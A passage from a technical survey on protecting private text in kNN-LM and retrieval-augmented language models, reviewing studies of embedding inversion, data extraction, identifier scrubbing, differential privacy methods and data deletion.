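A later study, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the main results and recovered some passwords from a real leak, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding model to capture. It also found that storing each number in an embedding as 8 bits weakened the attack while preserving search quality. But the attack used networks trained on uncompressed vectors, and an attacker who knew about the compression could train on compressed ones. The keys in a typical kNN-LM index are compressed about sixteen times more than these 8-bit vectors.

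Vec2Text needs separate training for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that works on any embedding model without this step and recovers the main meaning of a text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on two newer commercial models, taking about 60 hours on five graphics cards for each. On health questions of 60 to 80 characters, it recovered 47.4% exactly, ignoring capitalisation, from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's model. On general instructions, it recovered 24.5% and 18.5%. People had typed these questions to a chatbot, and many began with the same words, so the rates for patient records could be quite different.

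Many passage stores keep the original text next to the vectors because the system must put the retrieved passage in the prompt. An attacker who copies such a store gets the text directly, as does one who copies a kNN-LM's values. Inversion matters when the owner has tried to separate the vectors from the text. A kNN-LM's full-precision keys are the worst case here, because an attacker can recover the text one token at a time and check each step.

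## Reducing leakage by changing the data, the encoders and the settings

Huang and colleagues' leakiest system was a fine-tuned model with a datastore, and their attack recovered 54 identifiers from it. After they removed phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses from the Enron emails, the same attack recovered none. Perplexity rose by only 1.6% to 4.4%. Cleaning the text is therefore a good first step for a builder, but private passages that a program can't identify are much harder to protect.

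### Replacing identifiers before storage

The emails could leak from two places in that system, the datastore and the weights of the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues cleaned the text for both and compared three replacements for each identifier:

- the marker that GPT-2 uses for the end of a document
- a fixed dummy of the same type, such as 123-456-789 for every phone number
- a random public detail of the same type, such as a phone number from the web

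Perplexity was 16.83 with the end marker, 16.51 with the dummies and 16.38 with the public details, against 16.12 for the system without cleaning. The end marker probably does worst because it teaches the model that documents stop in mid-sentence, while a realistic number leaves the sentence intact. With the public details, though, the system may present a stranger's real phone number as an employee's, a risk that perplexity doesn't measure.

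In the preprint, Huang and colleagues report searching 1,000 candidates for identifiers, but in the published version they report 5,000. The first number is probably right, because the count of 54 for the uncleaned system matches their earlier count from 1,000 candidates.

In a kNN-LM, the builder has to clean the data before computing the keys. If the builder only blanks out the values afterwards, the keys that follow a phone number still depend on it, and an attacker with a copy of the keys might recover it. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) makes the related argument that, in systems that put passages in the prompt, later filters can't remove all the risk once raw documents reach the model.

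### What pattern matching misses

Huang and colleagues found the identifiers with regular expressions, which are search patterns for strings of a certain shape, and apparently used the same patterns to count leaks. A phone number in an unusual format could therefore remain in the data and, if it leaked, not be counted. The patterns cover three types of identifier, while HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, lists 18, including names and account numbers. The patterns would also not remove the password in one of the example emails that Huang and colleagues print, or the loan terms in another.

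Newer tools detect private details with a trained model. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free model that labels eight types of detail, including names, addresses and passwords. It found 98% of the private tokens in a synthetic benchmark. In a test on short sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the number, but only 32% when the number stood alone, as is common in email signatures. When the sentences spelled out digits as words, it found 67% of the details.

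Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same model on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. The scores account for both missed details and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The model averaged 0.78 on email addresses and 0.76 on phone numbers, but 0.49 on postal addresses and 0.40 on names. It scored below 0.04 on names in Ukrainian and Farsi text. The identifiers in Huang and colleagues' test are therefore among the easiest to find, and a builder can't expect the same success with names.

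In *Contrastive Privacy*, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) tested four ready-made redaction tools, each at its most inclusive setting, on 1,841 Enron emails that mention Ken Lay, the company's chairman. OpenAI's filter left his name in 225 emails, or 12%, perhaps partly because its name category covers only private people. Microsoft's Presidio left it in 17, Amazon's Comprehend in 9 and Google's Cloud DLP in none. But Cloud DLP kept a sentence about the recipient selling $101 million of Enron stock while urging employees to buy, which identifies Lay without naming him.

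Much of what a company wants to keep private isn't an identifier. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, collected 514 texts, 342 of them Enron emails, and listed the facts readers could infer from each. They then asked language models to remove the facts that a given security policy forbids, such as the terms of a negotiation. Masking words removed only 36% to 52% of the forbidden facts, depending on the model. Rewriting the whole text removed up to 81%, but the version that did so kept only 38% of the harmless facts. Heavy rewriting would probably also weaken a kNN-LM, because much of the lookup's gain comes from stored text that closely resembles the text being predicted.

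Even thorough cleaning leaves some information in the data. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model could still infer demographic details from a person's writing style after the researchers had removed all names and explicit disclosures.

A builder can improve a detector by training it on local examples. De Bourcy and colleagues trained theirs on a tenth of a set of synthetic legal and medical questions, and its score rose from 0.545 to 0.962. *Privasis* (2026) offers small cleaning models that run on the owner's machines, and a strict test for them. A cleaned record passes only if another model can't find the private detail, infer it, or guess it as closely from the cleaned text as from the original.

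The best replacement also depends on what the system does. In *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) cleaned emails, news articles and court cases for a system that summarises retrieved text. The summaries stayed closer to the originals when a label such as "person" replaced each private detail than when a language model invented a substitute. Realistic substitutes did better in Huang and colleagues' test of next-word prediction.

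### Why the query encoder matters most

A kNN-LM runs one model on the current text to compute both the query and the base prediction. If that model has trained on real phone numbers, it can produce them without the datastore. The model that computed the keys affects only which stored entries are closest to the query, and doesn't predict words itself.

Usually the same model does all of this, but Huang and colleagues also tried separate models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on the original emails and another on the cleaned emails, then used one for the keys and the other for the queries. The stored text appears to be the cleaned version in every case. The table gives perplexity, with the number of recovered identifiers in brackets.

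| Replacement | Both encoders cleaned | Only the query encoder cleaned | Only the key encoder cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| End marker | 16.83 (0) | 16.24 (0) | 16.32 (16) |
| Fixed dummy | 16.51 (0) | 16.29 (0) | 16.16 (22) |
| Random public detail | 16.38 (0) | 16.29 (1) | 16.20 (23) |

Cleaning only the key encoder left 16 to 23 identifiers recoverable, not far below the 28 that the attack recovered from the fine-tuned model with no datastore. Cleaning only the query encoder worked almost as well as cleaning both. Huang and colleagues don't explain the one phone number that the attack still recovered. It could be a public replacement number that also occurs in the emails.

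An uncleaned key encoder improves perplexity by 3.5% when identifiers are replaced with the end marker, but by only 0.5% when they are replaced with public details. Most builders can therefore use a single cleaned model for both jobs. Anyone who keeps an uncleaned key encoder should store it away from the live system or delete it once the datastore is complete, because a thief who copied its weights could extract identifiers from them.

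A builder can also skip fine-tuning and use a public model with a cleaned datastore. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but neither the model nor the datastore would contain the identifiers that the cleaning removed. With the uncleaned emails as its datastore, the public model had a perplexity of 18.41.

### λ, k and the temperature

Huang and colleagues varied the interpolation weight λ and the number of neighbours k for the fine-tuned model with the uncleaned datastore. Raising λ lowered perplexity and increased the number of recovered identifiers. But lowering λ can't make the system safer than its base model, and the fine-tuned model leaks identifiers by itself.

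Raising k improved both perplexity and privacy. With more neighbours, each private entry gets a smaller share of the weight. The size of this effect depends on how closely the attacker's prompt matches the stored text. Suppose the temperature is 1 and one entry is 5 units closer to the query than all the others, which are equally far away. The entry's weight is then 0.70 with 64 neighbours and 0.13 with 1,024. If it is 10 units closer, its weight is 0.997 with 64 neighbours and still 0.96 with 1,024. A larger k therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can guess the exact words before a secret.

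A higher temperature would help in that case. At a temperature of 2 with 1,024 neighbours, the entry that is 10 units closer would get a weight of 0.13 instead of 0.96. Huang and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 throughout, so the effects of raising it on leakage and perplexity remain unmeasured.

In a later test on the same Enron emails, *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) attacked GPT-2 with a small λ of 0.1 and a large k of 1,024 neighbours. The attack recovered 13 web addresses but no phone numbers or email addresses. This is fewer than the 35 identifiers from Huang and colleagues' public model, but the attacks differ. Yao and colleagues' attacker sees only the generated text, not the probabilities, and can repeat each prompt ten times. Their result therefore doesn't show how much protection the settings gave.

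As a defence, Yao and colleagues multiply every key and query by the same secret random matrix, which shortens each vector to 100 numbers. Distances stay roughly the same, but the order of the nearest neighbours changes a little, so the system may pick a word other than the private one. With this change, the attack on the emails recovered nothing. On a collection of web pages, with a version of Llama 3 as the base model, the number of recovered passages fell from 269 to 17.

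Identical vectors are still identical after the multiplication, so an attacker who types exactly the words that precede a secret will still retrieve the right entry. The values also stay readable to anyone who copies the files.

The loss in prediction quality is uncertain too. Yao and colleagues measured the perplexity of the text their system generated, not of held-out emails, so their figures can't be compared with Huang and colleagues'. Their question-answering test on court cases is more informative. The score was 90.3 with an ordinary lookup, 87.7 with the random matrix and 25.7 with no lookup.

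### Private text that no detector can label

When a builder can't tell which parts of the text are private, the remaining options are to keep the text out of the datastore, dilute it with public text, or limit which model trains on it. Huang and colleagues tried all three against the attack that looks for whole passages, using Wikipedia as the public text. The "mixed" model in the table trained on the emails plus an amount of Wikipedia text equal to 5% of the emails.

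| Key encoder trained on | Query encoder trained on | Datastore | Perplexity | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Emails | Emails | 16.12 | 656 |
| None | Emails | None | 20.63 | 620 |
| Emails | Emails | Wikipedia | 21.46 | 561 |
| Emails | Emails | Wikipedia and 50,000 private examples | 19.16 | 617 |
| Emails | Emails | Wikipedia and all emails | 19.02 | 632 |
| Mixed | Mixed | Wikipedia | 21.10 | 601 |
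| Emails | Mixed | Wikipedia | 21.12 | 545 |
| Mixed | Emails | Wikipedia | 21.43 | 498 |
| Public text only | Emails | Wikipedia | 22.90 | 451 |
| Emails | Public text only | Wikipedia | 31.57 | 54 |
| Public text only | Public text only | Wikipedia | 33.60 | 0 |
| Public text only | Public text only | Emails | 18.41 | 591 |

Adding a Wikipedia datastore raised the fine-tuned model's perplexity on emails from 20.63 to 21.46, and the public model's from 30.28 to 33.60. The smallest λ that Huang and colleagues tried was 0.1. At that weight, the public model's perplexity would be 30.28 ÷ 0.9 = 33.64 if the neighbours never held the right word, so the Wikipedia entries contributed almost nothing to predicting emails.

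Several of Huang and colleagues' statements about these results don't match their tables. For example, they write that using the email-trained model for keys and the public model for queries greatly reduces extraction and only slightly worsens performance. The number of extracted passages did fall to 54, but perplexity rose 47%, from 21.46 to 31.57. The public model with no datastore does better on both measures, with a perplexity of 30.28 and no extracted passages.

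The paper's conclusion reports a 24.1% reduction in risk at a perplexity of 21.12, but the reduction at that perplexity was 16.9%. The 24.1% reduction is from the row with a perplexity of 21.43. Both reductions are relative to the leakiest system, with 656 passages. The system in the better of the two rows leaks 20% less than the fine-tuned model without a datastore and predicts slightly worse.

They also write that mixed fine-tuning both improved perplexity and reduced risk. When the mixed model computed both keys and queries, perplexity improved from 21.46 to 21.10, but the number of recovered passages rose from 561 to 601. That increase could be due to chance.

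Diluting the emails with Wikipedia wasn't worthwhile either. With all the emails and Wikipedia in one datastore, the fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 19.02 and leaked 632 passages. The public model with only the emails in its datastore had a lower perplexity (18.41) and leaked fewer passages (591).

The medical transcriptions gave a similar result, although the public text, summaries of patient cases, was much closer to the private text. Adding those summaries as a datastore improved the fine-tuned model's perplexity from 12.00 to 11.32 but barely reduced leakage, from 769 passages to 759. Mixed fine-tuning raised perplexity to 12.32. Using the privately trained model for keys and the public one for queries cut leakage to 7 passages but roughly doubled perplexity to 23.01, an increase that Huang and colleagues call marginal. The public model with a datastore of the transcriptions had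 a lower perplexity than any of these, 9.70, and leaked 122 passages.

Leaving the base model untouched works better than the more complicated defences on both collections. But it still leaks hundreds of email passages, so it doesn't make unlabelled private text safe to offer to the public.

### An order of work for a builder

1. Decide who will be able to send prompts. If only people who may already read the documents can use the system, extraction through prompts matters much less, and the effort should go into protecting the files.
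2. Label the private details in a few hundred documents by hand and measure how many the detector finds. Train it on some of the labelled documents if it misses too many, and test it on the rest.
3. Replace the details, and only then compute the keys. Keep the original text off the server.
4. Start with a public base model. If its predictions aren't good enough, fine-tune it on the cleaned text only, and use that model for the queries.
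5. Raise k until perplexity stops improving. Then choose the smallest λ that gives acceptable predictions, and return text rather than probabilities.
6. Leave out documents that are sensitive as a whole, such as medical histories, unless a formal guarantee covers them.
7. Plant a few invented phone numbers in the text after cleaning, each in a single document, and try to extract them from the finished system. This test shows how easily an attacker can recover a secret that occurs only once.

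## Adding a differential privacy guarantee

Cleaning the text and changing the settings reduced what one known attack could recover. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about a single record, including attacks nobody has tried yet. No one appears to have built a kNN-LM with this guarantee, but researchers have applied differential privacy to parts of such a system and to the whole of some related systems.

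### The definition

Let A be a program that uses random numbers, such as a language model that samples its next token. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D contains a certain email and D′ doesn't. Under the definition, adding or removing the email can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ for rare exceptions. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and 22,000 at ε = 10. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that the email is in the data, then with δ = 0 the output can make them at most 73% sure at ε = 1, 95% sure at ε = 3 and 99.3% sure at ε = 5.

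In *Private-kNN*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) consider a guarantee meaningful when ε is about 1 and δ is well below one divided by the number of records. Many published systems use larger values of ε.

Two releases from the same data with privacy losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. But once a program has released a protected output, anyone can compute anything from it without further privacy loss, as long as the computation doesn't use the original data again.

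### Why a plain kNN-LM has no guarantee

Take a kNN-LM that samples its next token. Suppose one private entry lies so close to the query that it gives its token a high probability in the kNN distribution, p_kNN, and no other neighbour has the same token. With the entry in the datastore, the token's probability is λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM. Without the entry, it is (1 − λ) · p_LM. The entry therefore multiplies the probability by

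1 + (λ ÷ (1 − λ)) × (p_kNN ÷ p_LM)

If λ = 0.25, p_kNN = 1 and the base model gives the token a probability of one in a million, the factor is about 330,000. Its natural logarithm is 12.7, so ε is at least 12.7 for a single token. A password or an unusual surname could easily be this improbable to the base model. The factor has no upper limit, because p_LM can be arbitrarily small.

Lowering λ helps surprisingly little. In the same example, ε is 11.6 at λ = 0.1 and still 6.9 at λ = 0.001. λ would have to be less than two in a million to bring ε down to 1. Raising δ doesn't solve the problem either. The token appears a quarter of the time when the entry is present and almost never when it is absent, so δ would have to be about 0.25, whereas researchers typically set it to 0.00001.

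Greedy decoding doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. It involves no randomness, so one datastore entry can change an output's probability from zero to one. A service that returns exact probabilities has the same problem because its output is also deterministic.

### Private training with an unprotected datastore

The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary training to limit how much any single example can influence the weights. At each step, it computes a separate gradient (the proposed change to the weights) for each example in the batch. It shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed maximum length, adds the gradients up, and adds random noise in proportion to that maximum.

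Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails this way, with δ equal to one divided by the number of training examples. The table compares the results with those of their other models. Every system used the uncleaned emails as its datastore.

| Fine-tuning on the emails | Perplexity | Identifiers recovered | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 5 | 29.17 | 7 | 54 |
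| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 17.55 | 44 | 651 |
| Ordinary | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

(The paper's table labels both DP-SGD rows ε = 5, but its text gives ε = 10 for the second.)

At ε = 5 the system leaked little but predicted much worse than the public model with the same datastore, apparently because the noise damaged the model so badly that the lookup no longer worked well. At ε = 10 the system predicted slightly better than the public model but leaked more passages, almost as many as the model with ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD can improve the trade-off between privacy and prediction, but these two settings give little support for that, since neither is clearly better than using the public model unchanged.

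Huang and colleagues acknowledge that neither system as a whole has a differential privacy guarantee. DP-SGD protects only the weights. Every lookup still reads the original emails without noise, so a single datastore entry can affect the output as much as before.

Huang and colleagues also tested the ε = 10 model with a datastore of only Wikipedia text. The attack recovered 540 passages, compared with 561 after ordinary fine-tuning, and perplexity was slightly worse (22.83 against 21.46). They attribute the small improvement to the privacy lost by consulting a private datastore, but this system didn't have one, so the guarantee should have covered the whole system. A likelier explanation is that ε = 10 is a very weak guarantee. DP-SGD also protects one training example at a time, so the model can still learn a passage that recurs in many emails.

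### Adding noise to each lookup

Another approach leaves the private data as it is and protects each answer. Zhu and colleagues' Private-kNN does this for image classification. Its datastore pairs a vector for each private image with a label. For each query, the program does the following:

1. It draws a random subset of the datastore, finds the k nearest entries in it, and counts one vote per neighbour for each label.
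2. It adds random noise to the largest count. If the result is below about 60% of k, it gives no answer.
3. Otherwise it draws a new subset, counts again, adds fresh noise to every count and returns the label with the highest total.

Private-kNN gives each neighbour one vote, which makes the guarantee possible. Removing an entry lets another one into the list, so one label loses a vote and another may gain one, and moderate noise is enough to hide this change. In a kNN-LM, by contrast, the closest entry can take nearly all the weight.

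On a set of photographed digits, the program answered 2,939 of 6,000 queries at a total ε of 0.49. Zhu and colleagues then trained a new model on public images with these answers as labels. It was 91.6% accurate, compared with 92.8% without privacy protection. The new model never reads the private data, so it can answer any number of further queries without additional privacy loss. Someone could perhaps train a network to imitate a kNN-LM's lookup in the same way, using noisy lookups on public text as training data, but labelling millions of tokens would cause a large privacy loss.

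Private-kNN records a privacy loss against every entry for every query, even entries far from the query. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2021) introduced a way to track each individual's privacy loss separately. *Private Prediction Strikes Back!* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to nearest neighbours in a method called Ind-KNN. Each entry starts with a fixed privacy budget, which shrinks only when the entry is close enough to a query to contribute to the answer. Once the budget runs out, Ind-KNN stops using the entry.

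This works only if the program selects neighbours by a fixed similarity threshold. In a top-k list, each entry's place depends on all the others, so every entry would use up some of its privacy budget. Ind-KNN also adds more noise when there are more neighbours, which reduces the privacy loss for each of them. An entry with few neighbours therefore uses more of its budget each time it is selected. In a datastore of text, an isolated secret would exhaust its budget and be removed sooner than a common phrase.

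Ind-KNN sorted 800 news articles into four categories with 91.0% accuracy at ε = 2. In a test on 2,000 images, the median entry had used about ε = 1.2 of a total budget of 2.

*Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) extended individual budgets to systems that put retrieved examples in a prompt. The program retrieves the examples nearest to a question and divides them into groups. The language model answers the question once for each group, and the program takes a noisy vote over the answers. With ten groups, a guarantee of ε = 0.5 required noise with a standard deviation of about 10, as large as the number of votes. Accuracy fell on one of the two classification tasks.

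For questions that need a written answer, the program counts how many of the answers contain each word, uses a noisy test to release the most common words, and has the model write a final answer from those words alone. The privacy loss depends on the number of questions, not the length of the answers. A kNN-LM can't easily use this method because it searches the datastore again for every token.

The search index can also break the guarantee. Koskela and colleagues searched every entry because their proof requires that changing one record changes the retrieved list by at most one record. The centroids in a typical kNN-LM index are computed from the private keys, so changing one record could shift a centroid and change which clusters the program searches. They suggest computing the centroids with differential privacy, which would use some of the privacy budget.

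### The cost of a 200-token answer

Suppose a kNN-LM chose each token by a noisy vote among its neighbours, with equal votes. *Private-kNN* sets out the standard rules for adding up the cost of such votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the system releases m tokens, let ρ = m ÷ σ². The total cost is then at most

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

*Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) tests how much such systems leak in practice. For text classification, it uses 200 neighbours and noise with a standard deviation of 20 votes. With that noise and δ = 0.00001, ε is about 0.34 for one token. For an answer of 200 tokens, ρ is 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5, and ε is 0.5 + 2 × √(0.5 × 11.5), or about 5.3. Adding 0.34 two hundred times would give 68, so the formula gives a much lower total, but ε still grows with the length of the answer.

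| Tokens released | Total ε with noise of 20 votes | Noise needed for a total ε of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 7 votes |
| 200 (one answer) | 5.3 | 98 votes |
| 1,000 (five answers) | 13 | 219 votes |
| 20,000 (100 answers) | 98 | 980 votes |

The total privacy budget covers all users together, because people could pool the answers they receive. Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out that each user can have a separate budget if users keep their answers to themselves, but a public service can't assume they will.

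Drawing a random subset of the datastore for each lookup, as Private-kNN does, would lower these figures. *Auditing Private Prediction* includes each entry with probability 0.2. But a random fifth of the datastore usually lacks the closest match, so predictions would get worse.

Noise does much more harm here than in classification because the vocabulary is so large. With four classes, the largest of the four noise values is typically about one standard deviation. With 50,000 tokens, it is more than four. A 200-token answer at ε = 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of 98 votes, so some token that no neighbour carries would typically get more than 400 votes from noise alone. The right token would need a similar number of real votes, or about 40% of the usual 1,024 neighbours. Common words in predictable places could reach that, but names and numbers rarely would.

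### Mixing with a public model

Some methods use the randomness of sampling from a language model instead of adding noise. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) describe one such method, PMixED, in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*. It has no datastore but mixes probabilities much as a kNN-LM does. They split the private text into 80 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 small on each, storing only the small changes to the weights.

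For each token, the program selects each copy with probability 0.03, so it uses two or three on average. It mixes each selected copy's distribution with the public model's. The private copy gets the largest weight that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the public distribution. The program then averages the mixtures and samples a token. If it selects no copies, it uses the public model alone. The weight plays the same role as λ in a kNN-LM, but it shrinks wherever the private copy disagrees strongly with the public model. In the password example above, it would be almost 0.

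The analyst fixes the total budget and the number of tokens in advance, and the program divides the budget equally among the tokens. With ε = 8 for 1,024 tokens, PMixED's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 31.95, compared with 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for ordinary fine-tuning. DP-SGD's perplexity at the same ε was about one point higher than PMixED's. 1,024 tokens are enough for only five answers of 200 tokens, but spreading the same budget over 8,192 tokens raised PMixED's perplexity by only 1.6.

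At about 100,000 tokens, PMixED does no better than the public model. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), by the same researchers, proposes an adaptive version for this scale. For each token, this version first runs a noisy test that uses little of the privacy budget, and it answers from the public model alone if the private copies disagree too strongly with the public model. For the remaining tokens, it calculates the actual privacy loss from the distributions instead of assuming the worst case. It produced 99,840 tokens at ε = 5.25 with a perplexity of 29.99, better than DP-SGD's 32.53 at ε = 8.

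That ε is a different kind of guarantee, however. It depends on the private data, so publishing it, or stopping the service when it reaches a limit, reveals something about those data. The operator also learns its value only after the system has given its answers.

The noisy test also has to handle a large vocabulary, so Flemings and colleagues add noise only to the public model's most likely tokens, usually the top 20 to 100. Limiting the predictions themselves to these tokens would suit a kNN-LM badly, since a lookup is most useful when it supplies a word to which the base model gives a low probability.

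Both methods cover only plain sampling from the full distribution. Flemings and colleagues note that greedy decoding, or sampling from only the most probable tokens, could leak more.

An engineer could apply PMixED to a kNN-LM by splitting the datastore into parts, running a lookup in each and limiting each part's influence in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this. With 80 parts, each lookup would search just over 1% of the entries.

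### Protecting the datastore once

Abouelenein and Torki add the noise when they build the datastore, so the cost stays the same however many queries it answers. Their June 2026 method relies on hashing, which sorts similar vectors into the same bucket:

1. The program draws 24 random planes through the space of the vectors. For each record, it notes which side of each plane the vector falls on, which gives a 24-bit code. Records with the same code share a bucket. It repeats this with new planes to make T separate tables, usually four.
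2. In each bucket, it counts how many records have each label.
3. It adds random noise to every count, including the counts in empty buckets. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero, with a scale of T/ε.
4. It releases the planes and the noisy counts, and leaves out the vectors.

To answer a query, the program computes the query's code in each table, adds up the counts from the matching buckets and returns the label with the highest total. Each record adds one vote in each of the T tables, so removing it changes the counts by T in total, and the noise needs a scale of T/ε. With four tables, the scale is 0.8 at ε = 5 and 4 at ε = 1. The planes use none of the privacy budget because they don't depend on the data. Empty buckets also get noise, which prevents an attacker from learning that no record fell there. The guarantee is pure differential privacy,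 with δ = 0.

Abouelenein and Torki tested seven classification tasks with datastores of about 1,800 to 8,700 records. The table shows accuracy on the two tasks with the most classes and the average drop in accuracy across all seven.

| ε | TREC (6 types of question) | DBpedia (14 topics) | Average fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise or hashing | 94.4% | 98.8% | |
| 8 | 90.0% | 96.4% | 2.0 |
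| 5 | 87.4% | 95.4% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 93.6% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 74.4% | 87.9% | 6.0 |

The paper reports an average fall in accuracy of 5.0 at ε = 1, but its accuracy figures give 6.0. The headline figure of 2.6 is low partly because it includes two-class tasks, some of which lost almost no accuracy. Using fewer planes puts more records into each bucket, so noise affects the counts less, but the neighbours are less similar. On TREC, 16 planes did better than 24 at ε = 1 but worse at ε = 3 and above.

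They also ran a membership inference attack on DBpedia, giving the attacker the released datastore. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack was right 70.22% of the time without noise, 57.20% at ε = 5 and 53.60% at ε = 3. The abstract gives the 53.60% alongside the 2.6-point loss of accuracy, but that loss comes from a different setting, and the loss at ε = 3 is 3.4 points. The guarantee at ε = 3 would allow an attacker to be right up to 95% of the time, so a stronger attack might do better than this one.

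### From 14 classes to a vocabulary

Abouelenein and Torki leave a kNN-LM version of their method to future work and mention efficiency and calibration as problems. Efficiency is a problem because 24 planes and four tables give about 67 million buckets. If every bucket held a count for each of 50,000 tokens, there would be more than 3 trillion counts, and the program couldn't skip the zeros because they need noise too. Fewer planes would shrink the files but mix more unrelated contexts in each bucket.

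The second problem is that the largest noise total grows with the number of classes. At ε = 5 with four tables, it is typically about 3 among 14 classes with no votes and about 12 among 50,000 tokens with no votes. An entry adds at most four votes, one per table, so a token stored once would usually score below some token with no votes.

The noise is meant to suppress tokens such as those in a phone number, but it would also suppress the near-copies behind much of the lookup's gain on Wikipedia. The gain from common words, which many neighbours support, would probably survive better. Nobody has measured how much the lookup would improve perplexity under a differential privacy guarantee.

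### One entry and one person

A record in a kNN-LM's datastore is one token of someone's text, so protecting one record only hides whether that token was there. This is much less than most people would expect from a privacy guarantee.

The phone number from the extraction example shows the difference. One stored entry raises the probability of the right digit from 0.075 to 0.325, a factor of 4.3, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.5. The number has ten digits, each with its own entry. Together the ten entries raise the chance of sampling the whole number from about 1 in 180 billion to 1 in 76,000, which corresponds to an ε of 14.7.

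When δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one entry becomes a guarantee of m × ε for someone who owns m entries. A 300-token email has 300 entries, so an entry-level ε of 1 would become 300 for the whole email, which is essentially no protection. To protect the whole email at ε = 5, the hashed datastore would need noise with a scale of 300 × 4 ÷ 5 = 240 instead of 0.8. Protecting an employee with thousands of emails would take far more noise. A builder could limit how many entries each person contributes, but that would discard most of the text from the people who write the most.

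The existing tests mostly avoid the problem of one person contributing many records. Koskela and colleagues kept one question per document and assumed that each belonged to a different person. Huang and colleagues' DP-SGD protects individual training examples, so someone who wrote many emails gets a weaker guarantee than the stated ε.

Flemings and colleagues' PMixED handles this better because its guarantee covers a whole part of the private text. If the builder puts everything by one person into the same part, the guarantee covers all of that person's text. The builder still has to know whose text is whose. A customer's address that appears in emails from several employees would be in several parts, and the guarantee for any one part would not cover every copy of the address.

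## Deleting personal data and meeting data-protection law

No kNN-LM is guaranteed to hide everything one person wrote, so its operator has to be able to remove that person's text on request. An engineer can list and delete the datastore entries that came from a document, and later predictions will not use them. The only sure way to remove the same text from a model's weights is to retrain the model without it. Finding every copy of the text and clearing the other places that still hold it is harder than deleting the datastore entries.

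### Tracing a prediction to stored text

The datastore normally keeps its values in the order of the original text, so a table of each document's starting position is enough to trace any entry to its source. For the 500,000 Enron emails, this table would take about 4 MB. A builder who shuffles the entries has to save a document number for each one instead, preferably outside the live system.

The system can also calculate how much each neighbour adds to a prediction. A neighbour that carries the chosen token adds λ times its weight to that token's probability. In the five-neighbour example for *Carmen*, with λ at 0.25, the nearest entry adds 0.25 × 0.446, or about 0.11, and the other *Carmen* entry adds 0.05. The base model supplies the remaining 0.13 of the probability, which nobody can trace to a document.

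Deleting an entry has a different effect from subtracting its contribution. Without the nearest entry, the other four would share its weight, and the probability of *Carmen* would fall by only 0.07, from 0.29 to 0.22. (In a real system, a new neighbour would also join the list.)

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, accounts for such effects. It measures how much the result changes when an entry joins a set of other entries, and averages this over all possible sets. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find which words in a supplied document support each word of a model's answer. After the model writes its answer in the ordinary way, a program builds a small datastore from the document, with one entry per token, and uses it only to trace the answer back to the document.

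For each answer token, the program retrieves the nearest entries and scores any subset of them 1 if the subset's nearest entry carries that token, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three entries, in order of distance, carry the right token, a wrong one and the right one. Their Shapley values are 0.83, −0.17 and 0.33, which add up to 1. The wrong entry's value is negative because adding it to a subset that contains only the third entry lowers the score from 1 to 0.

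With Llama 3, this method found the right source passage in 92.5% of 1,319 examples, compared with 83.9% for a method that matches hidden states directly. On another set of 197 examples, the figures were 82.2% and 70.8%. On news summaries, a method that tests the effect of leaving out sentences found more influential ones. Xiao and colleagues warn that the datastore itself may expose users' information.

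They did not test a kNN-LM, in which a 200-token answer can involve 204,800 neighbours. Tracing every token would give an unreadable list of sources, so it is more useful to trace only a few, for example to find the email that a phone number came from.

### Keeping riskier text out of the weights

*SILO Language Models* describes a system designed to make deletion easy. The researchers kept riskier text out of the model's weights and put it in datastores that they can change at any time. They collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text and trained their main model on the 100 billion with the fewest conditions attached, more than half of which are program code. They built a separate datastore of up to 1 billion entries for each kind of test text.

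The table gives test perplexities. The comparison model is again Pythia, which trained on the riskier kinds of text too.

| Test text | SILO alone | With kNN lookup | With a retrieved passage in the prompt | Pythia alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
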